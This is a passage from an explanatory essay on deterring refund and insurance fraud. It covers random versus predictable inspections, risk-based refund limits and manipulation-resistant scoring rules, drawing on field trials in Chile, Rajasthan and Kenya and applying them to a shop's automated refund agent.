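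Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested these ideas with Chile's fisheries agency during the ban in September 2015. Vendors there travel in groups, called circuits, which set up in different markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections. Inspectors visited some of these on a regular schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., and others on days that varied at random. Separately, the researchers assigned some circuits to one visit a week and others to two. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

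Inspectors' records couldn't show how much hake they had missed. The researchers therefore sent 29 mystery shoppers on about 900 visits to ask for hake, even when none was on display. The shoppers found vendors keeping fish in coolers behind the stall, or putting fresh fish on ice and claiming to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made that claim.

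Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant, so counting only visible fish would have overstated the inspections' success.

| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls selling any hake, in percentage points |
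|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 |

The difference between the two schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). Predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to days and markets that inspectors didn't visit. The agency itself chose which of a circuit's markets to inspect, partly for convenience, so the evidence on where vendors moved is weaker than the main result.

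Two visits a week also did worse than one, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). The two groups' sales were similar at the start of the month and then diverged, as the model would predict. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after four visits almost all of them were. But the researchers had not planned their tests of learning before the trial. An operator has good reason to make its reviews unpredictable but much less reason to do fewer of them.

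The researchers also tried asking consumers not to buy hake in September, using letters, flyers and posters. This reduced sales by about as much as inspections did, and vendors in markets that had only this campaign didn't hide fish at all. Making an offence less profitable gives people no practice at getting past an inspector. Replacing broken goods instead of refunding them gives a shop the same advantage.

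### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in Rajasthan, India, where police had rarely checked drivers for alcohol. The trial covered 40 police stations in a 2010 pilot and 183 in the main phase in 2011. Each local police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then set up every checkpoint at the best of the three, on the same day each week where possible. Others rotated among all three on random days, and a control group held no checkpoints. In the main phase, the stations with checkpoints held one, two or three a week for two to three months.

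In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues credit rotating checkpoints with cutting night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. In their detailed results, these figures are for all stations with checkpoints, fixed or rotating, during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the evidence on deaths is weaker (*p* = 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

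The number of drunk drivers police caught would have been a poor guide to these results. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked. Many drivers had probably just changed roads, since accidents hadn't fallen significantly, but a police chief could have mistaken the decline for a drop in drunk driving. The number caught at rotating checkpoints didn't decline this way, because drivers had no road they could rely on.

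To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues model drivers as facing a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing them. Each night, a driver chooses one of three roads or stays at home, and sees whether there is a checkpoint only on the road they take. The driver keeps track of the chance that a crackdown is still going on (*π*), the chance that it ends on a given night (*η*), and the chance of meeting a checkpoint on each road while it lasts (*λ*). After a trip without a checkpoint, the driver's belief that the crackdown will still be on the next night becomes

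(1 − *η*) × *π*(1 − *λ*)/(*π*(1 − *λ*) + 1 − *π*)

Fitting the model to the trial data suggests that drivers initially put *η* at 20.7%. A driver who has just met a checkpoint on the first road knows there is a crackdown, and so puts the chance that it continues the next night at 79%. If the driver then takes the second road, where *λ* starts at 11.9%, and meets no police, the driver's belief that the crackdown is still on falls to 61%. The driver's estimate of *λ* for that road falls only to 10.6%, because drivers acted as if they already had about eight nights' experience of it.

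Drivers had much weaker beliefs about the third road, so one or two trips without meeting police could convince them that it was safe. This would explain why fixed checkpoints failed to reduce accidents even though they also kept some drunk drivers off the second road. At the end of the trial, police held one checkpoint on the second road in every area. They caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there in areas with fixed checkpoints than in the control group, although the fixed checkpoints had never been on that road.

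More frequent checks seem to have helped in Rajasthan, provided they rotated. J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, reports in its summary *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* that rotating checkpoints reduced accidents more when police held them more often, though the estimates are noisy. One possible reason for the difference from Chile is that drunk drivers could learn where the police were but not how to pass a breath test, while fish vendors could also learn how to deceive an inspector. Refund review is more like the fish inspections, because if a reviewer relies on a photograph and a story, users can get better at producing both.

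### Varying the check, and sometimes not checking

Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, argues that any auditing method has weaknesses, and that people who face the same method many times can learn to exploit them. An auditor can slow this learning by choosing among several methods at random.

Suppose the shop's reviewers can either compare a claim with the courier's delivery photograph or phone the customer to ask about the damage. Each check catches 60% of false claims from users who haven't met it before, and 20% from users who have. If reviewers always use the photograph, the detection rate for a user falls to 20% after one review. If they pick a check at random each time, it falls only to 40% after the first review, and users need three reviews on average to meet both checks. To remove the expected gain from a false $150 request when the penalty is $1,000, the shop would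 have to review 22% of requests at a detection rate of 60%, 33% at 40%, and 65% at 20%.

Varying the check helps only if the alternatives are good. If the phone call caught 10% of false claims from users who had never received one, choosing randomly between the call and the photograph would catch 15% from a user who knew about the photograph. The shop would do better to keep using the photograph.

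American and international standards already require financial auditors to be unpredictable. *Increase your fraud auditing effectiveness by being unpredictable!*, a guide for auditors, lists 17 ways to do it.

Okat concludes that an auditor can benefit from sometimes refusing to audit, even when audits cost nothing. In the refund example, a user might make a genuine $20 claim today and plan a false $190 claim for next month, which the shop will review with the same check. Reviewing the genuine claim saves nothing, but it lowers the chance of catching the false one from 60% to 20%. That costs the shop $76 on average (40% of $190), even if the review is free.

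Skipping reviews has its own drawback, since people also learn from getting away with something. In *Fraud Power Laws*, Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024) model a manager who falsifies a company's earnings without knowing how good its monitor is. Each time the monitor misses a fraud, the manager thinks less of the monitor, and the frauds grow steeply. They suggest this explains why very large frauds are relatively common among detected frauds.

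The same could happen at the shop. Suppose a user believes that the shop reviews 15% of requests, as if they had seen 3 reviews in 20 requests. If reviewers catch every false request they review, the user expects to lose $22.50 on a false $150 request. After ten more requests without a review, the user's estimate falls to 3/30, or 10%, and they expect to gain $35 from the same false request. Even if the shop does review 15% of requests, about one user in five would go ten requests without a review.

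So the shop wants users to know that it checks claims, but not how. In Brazil, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* found that when one more neighbouring municipality was audited, mayors reduced their own corruption by 7.5% in places with local media to report the audit. In Chile, knowledge of how to evade inspections seems to have spread. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected area hid hake or passed it off as frozen, while none did so further away.

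### When predictable enforcement works better

The economist Edward Lazear pointed out in 2006 that spreading a few checks thinly may deter nobody, while announcing where they will be at least deters people there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reach a similar conclusion about the long run in their model. The best policy is to make visits equally likely at every market when there are enough inspectors, and to concentrate on one market when there are too few.

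Suppose the shop can review only 5% of its requests. If it spreads these reviews evenly, a false $150 request would still earn $92.50 on average, even if reviewers catch every false request they check. If a third of requests involve electronics, the shop could instead review 15% of those and nothing else. A false $150 claim for electronics would then lose $22.50 on average, and the shop could say so publicly.

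Concentrating reviews on electronics claims works if dishonest users can't easily switch to claiming for something else, or if electronics account for most of the losses. The choice also depends on how deterrence grows with the review rate. Concentrating reviews makes sense if people need a high risk of review to be deterred. If even a small risk deters many of them, the first few reviews in each category have the most effect, so it is better to spread reviews out.

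Banerjee and colleagues' model also supports concentrating checkpoints in some circumstances. They simulated how a police station could best use 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given drivers' actual beliefs, police should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 12 of the 20 away from the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign first would raise this to 72%. But if drivers already had accurate and firm beliefs about how crackdowns work, the best policy would be a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 97%. Drivers would then only need to notice that the crackdown had begun. Police would still have to keep some checkpoints on the other roads, or drivers would move there immediately. These are simulations, and the last one assumes drivers with far more experience of enforcement than anyone in Rajasthan had.

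Predictable timing can also be cheaper than random timing, depending on whether cheating makes an arrangement last longer or end sooner. Random timing works better when cheating ends it sooner, as with a bank that must manage its risks carefully. Suppose a bank that cheats has an even chance of failing each month before anyone inspects it. Suppose also that both sides value something a month away at 90% of what it is worth today, and that an inspection is certain to expose past cheating and end the arrangement. Each month of delay then multiplies the weight of an inspection for a cheating bank by 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. An inspection in exactly two months has a weight of 0.45², or about 0.20, while one that is equally likely in one month or three has a weight of (0.45 + 0.45³)/2, or about 0.27. Random timing therefore deters cheating about a third more, and the expected cost of inspecting an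 honest bank that stays in business is almost the same either way.

The result is reversed for a researcher trying to make a discovery, because honest work may end the project early by succeeding, while cheating prolongs it and keeps the funding coming. A fixed review date is then preferable, since a random one would cost the funder about a third more and deter cheating hardly any better. If cheating does not affect how long the arrangement lasts, fixed and random dates are equally good.

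Randomly choosing to inspect after either one month or three wouldn't work in practice, because anyone who got through the first month without an inspection would know they were safe until the third. To prevent this, the chance of inspection has to stay constant. If inspections sometimes miss past cheating, a second one right after the first is unlikely to find anything new. It can then be best to leave a gap after each inspection before random ones resume, or even to inspect at fixed intervals.

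A refund account is more like the bank, because making only honest claims doesn't end the relationship early, while a false claim may be discovered in some other way. Random timing is therefore better for the shop. A short gap after each review does no harm if the next review covers every claim the user has made since the last one.

Without that look back at earlier activity, the time between reviews is a safe period. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, which are inspected unannounced about once a year, but 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes reduce staffing and care after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase them again as the next one approaches. Patients are more likely to die while effort is low. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the current inspections save 886 lives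 a year, and that unpredictable timing would increase this number by 10% without extra inspections. The regulator would have 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week, because some would go longer without a visit.

Random selection can create safe periods too. According to the World Bank's development blog, the Indian state of Jharkhand chose places to audit at random from 2016 to 2019, but without replacement. Officials could work out their own risk by seeing who had already been audited. A shop that reviewed every user once a year in random sequence would have the same problem. It could avoid this by deciding at random, independently for each order, whether to review it.

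Some people may wrongly think they are safe after a review. In laboratory experiments, tax compliance often falls after an audit. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper, 2022) shows that a statistical effect alone could produce this result. People who already comply fully can't comply more, so any change in their compliance has to be a decrease. This evidence is too uncertain to justify extra reviews of people who have just had one.

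### Reviews that reveal less

For the refund agent, this research suggests changing what reviewers check as well as how often. The software can pick the check at random when it selects an order for review, and use the same check again if the user resubmits the claim. The shop could also save its best check for large claims, so that few users see it.

Explaining a refusal can show a dishonest user how to change the next claim. If a shop's agent rejects a damage claim because the courier's photograph shows an undamaged parcel, the user can say next time that the damage was inside the box. But an honest customer needs to know the reason for a refusal in order to appeal it, and the law may require an explanation. The shop could tell customers which fact in their claim it disputes, without revealing what else it checked or how close the claim came to passing. The agent shouldn't have access to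 those details, since a user could talk it into revealing them.

Users also learn from passing a review. Vendors in Chile learned from visits in which inspectors accepted the story about frozen fish. If the shop pays first and reviews afterwards, users who pass the review never find out that it took place, so they can't tell which false stories get through. Published review figures can then make users aware of the risk without giving them practice. Banerjee and colleagues' simulation of an announced campaign suggests that this could help, as does research on financial audits. The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes the audit research, which found that auditors may deter fraud by signalling that they will plan their audits strategically.

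This largely resolves the conflict between deterring users now and teaching them to cheat later, but only for claims that the shop can afford to pay before checking. Users will notice a review that delays a payment, so the shop has to weigh the false claims it stops now against those it will miss later. More reviews are probably worthwhile if the check uses evidence that the user can't alter, such as the courier's records. If it relies on the user's photograph, extra reviews may mostly give users practice at cheating.

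An operator also needs to tell whether users are giving up cheating or getting better at it, because reviewers catch fewer false claims in both cases. Chile's mystery shoppers and Rajasthan's accident records provided an independent measure. Without telling the reviewers, a shop could have employees submit false claims that copy the latest tricks and track what share gets through. If that share rises while reviewers catch fewer false claims from real users, users have probably learned what the reviewers look for.

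### Faster learning online

Inspectors visited fish vendors once or twice a week, and after four visits almost all the vendors still selling hake had learned to disguise it. At a 5% review rate, a shop's users would need to make about 80 requests to be reviewed four times. A household that makes twelve claims a year would take nearly seven years to reach that number. Eighty people in a chat group could reach it in a day if each made one claim and told the others what happened.

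Neither trial involved sharing on that scale. Banerjee and colleagues looked for signs that drivers were warning each other, such as a sharp drop in arrests in the days after a checkpoint, and found none. In Chile, the tricks for hiding fish reached only a few vendors in nearby markets. Online, the total number of reviews may matter more than the number each user goes through, and everyone could learn a shop's checks even if it rarely reviews the same person twice.

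The penalties also differ. A vendor who paid a fine could return to the market the next day and use what they had learned from the inspection, whereas the shop closes the account of anyone it catches. Closing accounts slows learning only if new ones are expensive. Both trials were also short and began in places where people had little experience of enforcement, so they can't show what happens after years of unpredictable reviews.

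On the other hand, a shop can make its checks unpredictable more easily than Chile's fisheries agency could, since the agency's inspectors had to be on call for longer to make unpredictable visits. A shop's software can choose a different check for every order with almost no extra effort, though reviewers still have to learn to carry out each check well.

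## Replacing one threshold with a risk score

A shop can also vary the limit according to risk. Its software can give each request a risk score, which estimates how likely the request is to be false, and let the agent pay larger amounts when the score is low. The score might use the customer's history (how much they have bought and kept), the device (whether other accounts have used it), the item (headphones are easier to resell than a lamp) and the customer's behaviour (claiming within minutes of delivery).

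The $200 threshold was the break-even point for a $6 review if 3% of requests are false. A risk score replaces the 3% with an estimate of the probability that a particular request is false, so the request's threshold becomes $6 divided by that probability.

| Request | Estimated chance that it is false | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of five years, usual phone, broken lamp | 0.5% | $1,200 |
| Average request | 3% | $200 |
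| Two-week-old account, broken headphones | 10% | $60 |
| The same, from a device that three other accounts have used | 30% | $20 |

These estimates are invented, and the limits are only as reliable as the score. The shop would probably cap the limits at a few hundred dollars, since a $1,200 mistake is expensive. Like the threshold, the score should be set by code outside the language model. Otherwise, users could raise their limits by telling the model a more convincing story.

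### What users can still share

If a fixed threshold is a multiple of $50 up to $500, one person in a chat group of 100 can find it in four requests and tell the other 99. With individual limits, each member has to search separately, which could take the group 400 requests, many of which would go to review. If one member posts that a $190 claim went through, the others still don't know whether their own $190 claims would. A large penalty can therefore deter them, as it can deter a user who doesn't know a fixed threshold.

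Searching for the limit may also change it, because a user who makes several claims in a month gives the shop a reason to lower it.

But an individual limit is still a threshold, and a user who finds it has the same reason to stay just below it. People with similar accounts can also compare results. Advice on how to raise a limit spreads even more easily, because it works for many people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a quick search suggesting that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

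Individual limits make bunching easier to interpret. The shop can compare each request with the limit that applied to it. Prices wouldn't cause honest refunds to cluster just below each customer's own limit, so an excess there would be better evidence of gaming than an excess below a single $200 threshold.

### Contactless cards in Britain

British banks recently became free to make this change for contactless cards, which let people pay in shops without entering a PIN. The old rules, which anyone could look up, allowed up to £100 per payment and required banks to ask for the PIN after either £300 of contactless spending or five contactless payments in a row. Someone who stole a card just after its owner had entered the PIN could spend £300, or up to £500 if the bank counted payments instead of pounds.

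Since 19 March 2026, banks have been able to skip the PIN for any payment they identify as low-risk, according to *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that banks can consider a customer's usual spending and location, as well as the amount, running total and number of payments.

The FCA acted after the prime minister asked regulators to support economic growth. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) gives more specific reasons. Prices had risen since the regulator last set the limits in 2021, and fraud detection had improved. People who paid by phone could already exceed the limits, because the phone checks a fingerprint, face or PIN.

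Contactless fraud was also low. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) cites an industry estimate of about 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p per £100 for all unauthorised fraud. Contactless fraud losses in 2023 were £41.5 million, about 6% of all unauthorised fraud losses. But the industry collected these figures while the limits were in force, which may be one reason they are so low.

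Of the 155 responses from the public, 84% opposed the change. People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, but their concerns were reasonable. Many expected more fraud, and many wanted to set their own limits. The payments industry generally supported the change, though several firms wanted to keep a common limit for single payments to avoid confusing customers and shops. Diane Brocklebank of the Payments Innovation Forum, in a comment published by Electronic Payments International, called the £100 cap blunt but "one that consumers understood".

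The FCA replied that most objections assumed banks would raise or remove their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. Banks must also reimburse customers for most unauthorised payments, so they have a financial reason to prevent fraud. The trade body UK Finance said that most consumers would see no immediate change. The FCA's first point holds only while banks keep their current limits, and if most do, the change will provide little evidence of how thieves respond to limits they can't look up.

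Britain already has a stricter version of this rule for online payments. A bank may skip extra checks on larger payments only if its fraud rate is below a level set by the FCA. If fraud rises above that level, the bank must tell the FCA and stop using the exemption until the rate falls. A shop could set itself a similar rule and return to one low limit for everyone whenever random reviews find too many false claims.

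A risk score probably works better against card thieves than against dishonest customers. A thief is likely to spend differently from the card's owner, but a customer who makes false refund claims created their own account history and can make it look normal.

### Which insurance claims to investigate

Insurers have used scores for much longer. Dionne and colleagues, whose estimates for a European car insurer showed how much better warning signs work than random selection, also set out how to turn those signs into a decision. Each sign is either present or absent. For every combination of signs, let *p*_f be its frequency among fraudulent claims and *p*_n its frequency among honest ones. If a share *f* of all claims are fraudulent, the chance that a claim with this combination is fraudulent is

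*p*_f × *f*/(*p*_f × *f* + *p*_n × (1 − *f*))

The insurer ranks the combinations by *p*_f/*p*_n and investigates every claim above a cut-off.

The researchers compared 673 claims that investigators had classed as established or suspected fraud with 1,129 that appeared honest. They found 13 signs that helped to tell the two groups apart, including falsified documents, reluctance to provide originals, changes to the initial claim and pressure for a quick settlement. Each sign can be present or absent, so the 13 signs can combine in 8,192 ways.

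With 8% of claims fraudulent, a claim with none of the signs had about a 0.7% chance of being fraudulent. The weakest sign on its own raised this to 1%. The best cut-off was a combination of signs about 3.2 times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. A claim with that combination had a 22% chance of being fraudulent, the point at which investigating an average claim just pays for itself. About 58% of the claims above the cut-off would be fraudulent. An insurer that also wanted to deter fraud would set the cut-off lower.

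Injury claims in Massachusetts provide similar evidence. *The Economics of Insurance Fraud Investigation* found that insurers could save significantly more from independent medical examinations of claimants if they scored claims for suspicion. The insurers were probably ordering too many of these examinations.

A risk score can be trained only on fraud that someone has found. Dionne and colleagues took a random sample of about 1,000 claims that the insurer had considered honest, and 55 of them contained some indication of fraud. Without some random reviews, a shop's score would never be trained on cases like these and would keep rating them as safe.

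### Paying less when nobody can check

Some claims are hard to verify even with careful investigation. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, argue that an insurer should then pay less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, especially when the claims are easy to exaggerate. This makes exaggeration less profitable, but the insurer can only reduce payments so much because claimants may sue.

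They tested this on nearly 13,000 American car accident injury claims. The University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* reports how much insurers paid for each extra dollar of financial loss, such as medical bills and lost wages. The last column also includes compensation for pain and suffering, which usually rises with financial loss.

| Type of claim | Paid towards the financial loss | Total paid |
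|---|---|---|
| Sprains | $0.71 | $1.02 |
| Other injuries | $0.78 | $1.54 |
| Claims including lost wages | $0.71 | $1.03 |
| Claims without lost wages | $0.80 | $1.60 |

Sprains are hard to diagnose, and a claimant can increase lost wages by staying off work longer. Insurers paid less for both sprains and lost wages, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern could appear if claims staff didn't believe part of what these claimants said and had no plan to deter others.

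A food delivery company has the same problem when a customer says a meal arrived cold. A reviewer can't check the temperature afterwards, so sending the claim to a human achieves little. If the agent refunded 70% of the price, a false claim for a $40 meal would still bring in $28. A partial refund would also underpay every honest customer, which consumer law may not allow. Full compensation in store credit would be fairer, and still less attractive than cash to someone who is lying.

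### How users change their scores

Claimants can control many of the signs that insurers look for. Someone who knows that pressing for a quick settlement looks suspicious can wait. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. People who know the rule used to classify them change whatever it measures about them to get a better result, as long as the result is worth the trouble.

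Suppose the shop gives each account a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a lower risk, and lets the agent pay claims from accounts that score at least 60. Passing is worth $30 to a user. Each extra point takes time and effort that the user values at $2, for instance because the score counts product reviews and the user has to write them. A user will add up to 15 points, so every account that started at 45 or more can pass.

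The shop could raise the pass mark to 75. Buying enough points is then worthwhile only for accounts that started at 60 or more, the ones the shop wanted to accept. But an honest customer who started at 60 has to put $30 worth of effort into pointless reviews, and one who doesn't know the rule will fail. The higher mark also works only if points cost everyone the same. A user whose software writes reviews for $0.50 a point could start at 15 and still pass.

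Dionne and colleagues allow for users who hide warning signs. If a sign appears in a share *α*_f of fraudulent claims and *α*_n of honest ones, and a share *s* of dishonest claimants can hide it, the sign is still useful as long as

(1 − *s*) × *α*_f > *α*_n

For example, suppose that 40% of false refund requests and 10% of genuine ones come from a device that another account has used. With 3% of requests false and a $6 review, the break-even limits would be:

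| Share of dishonest users who can hide the shared device | Limit if the device is shared | Limit if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $55 | $297 |
| Half | $103 | $224 |
| Three-quarters | $200 | $200 |

Once three-quarters of dishonest users can hide the sign, it carries no information and the limit returns to $200 for everyone. If the shop didn't notice, it would be worse off than with a fixed threshold, because a dishonest user who bought a second phone could claim up to $297 without review.

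### A rule built to resist manipulation

In a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues tried to design a rule that accounts for how people react to it. Lenders there use records of how people use their phones to decide how much to lend them, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it guessed about them from their phone use, such as whether they had a high income.

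The app first recorded people's normal habits. The researchers then paid participants to change one habit at a time, to see how easily they could. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours for each cent offered per person called.

These results show how people would react to a rule. If a rule pays *β* for each unit of some habit *x*, and changing the habit by Δ costs a person ½*α*Δ², the person gains most by setting Δ = *β*/*α*. People therefore change a habit more when it is easier to change. An ordinary rule uses the *β* that works best for people's original habits, *x*, while the researchers' rule uses the *β* that works best for *x* + *β*/*α*, the habits people will have once they know the rule.

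The ordinary rule for identifying high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent. The manipulation-resistant rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send. It paid 0.542 cents for each outgoing call, almost as much as the ordinary rule's 0.625 cents.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some saw the exact formula and could use a calculator to try out different habits. The table shows how far payments typically were from the correct amount, across guesses about income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

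| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed manipulation-resistant one increased error by 8%.

Neither rule was accurate, though, and their errors were larger than the average payment of about $3. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes, and each rule used just three habits. The results for disclosed rules also come from fewer than 500 weekly observations. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a rule when they see it, and encouraging evidence that a designer can reduce the damage.

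Many companies instead keep the rule secret and re-estimate it as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case designed to show how badly this approach can perform. The ordinary rule's average squared error was 0.27 before people reacted and 3,961 afterwards. It fell to 8.4 after two re-estimates and 2.1 after 100, while the manipulation-resistant rule started at 1.9. A shop that relied on re-estimating would lose money to false refunds in the early rounds.

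A shop could ask its fraud staff which features are easiest to fake, since it can hardly pay customers to practise deceiving it. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would react. Estimates of how hard each feature was to change, derived from these predictions, had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. For refunds, the customer's story and photograph would probably be the easiest features to change, and the courier's records among the hardest.

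### Building a good record in order to spend it

A long purchase history is harder to fake than a patient tone, but users can build one up. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Lenders may welcome this, since people who save are probably more likely to repay. But a good record is a problem when someone builds it only to make a large false claim later.

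Under the rule that limits automatic refunds to 10% of what a customer has bought and not returned in the past year, a customer with $2,000 in purchases can make a false claim for $199. If they wanted the goods anyway, building that purchase history cost them nothing extra. If they bought the goods only to build the history and resold them at 95% of the price, they lost $100 on the resale and still come out $99 ahead. If they resold them at 90%, they lost $200 on the resale and end up $1 behind.

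The shop should therefore count each dollar of a customer's past purchases only once. Otherwise the same $2,000 in purchases could support a false claim every month. Under the 10% rule, every dollar the agent refunds without review would use up $10 of past purchases, so a shop that makes a 10% profit on its sales would lose no more to a customer who makes false claims than it had already earned from them.

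Closing an account is a severe penalty only for someone who plans to keep using it. An account's limit may therefore be highest when its owner is about to leave and has the least to lose. The shop can't easily tell who is about to leave, which is another reason to include its best customers in random reviews.

### Unequal treatment and unexplained delays

Scores treat people differently by design. Under the rule Dionne and colleagues estimated, the insurer would investigate about 16% of claims from drivers who had no insurance for damage to their own cars, and about 6% from drivers who did. Both figures exclude drivers whose cars seemed too expensive for their incomes. A refund score that used a customer's neighbourhood or the age of their phone could similarly delay refunds to poorer customers.

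Scores can also favour people who are good at gaming them. In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. An honest customer may wait longer than a dishonest one who has studied the score.

A fixed threshold isn't neutral either, because it delays everyone who makes a large claim, including customers with years of honest purchases. With a score, the shop can at least use random reviews to estimate what share of each group's honest requests it delays. If it delays 4% of honest requests from one group and 12% from another, it can look for the feature responsible and decide whether the accuracy that feature adds justifies the difference. Similarly, a British bank that changes its contactless limits should monitor the results for different groups of customers, including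 those with legally protected characteristics, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document*.

Measurement doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If one group makes more false claims, an accurate score will delay its honest members more often. The shop can limit the harm by using only the customer's own record and by letting a poor score lead to a review but never directly to a refusal.

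This also makes refusals easier to explain. A customer can do little with the information that their score was 41. If the agent uses the score only to choose which claims to send for review, the reviewer can refuse a claim because the courier's photograph contradicts it, and the customer can dispute that reason. Refusing claims because of their scores would be much harder to defend, especially under the EU's rules on explaining automated decisions.

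The shop still has to explain the delay. Under a fixed threshold, it can say that a person checks every claim of $200 or more. With a score, it could name the main reasons, such as a new account or several recent claims, but dishonest users would then know what to change. The Kenyan results suggest that giving reasons does less harm when the score relies on things that are hard to change. Customers who learn that account age matters can't make a new account older, though a dishonest one may buy an old account instead.
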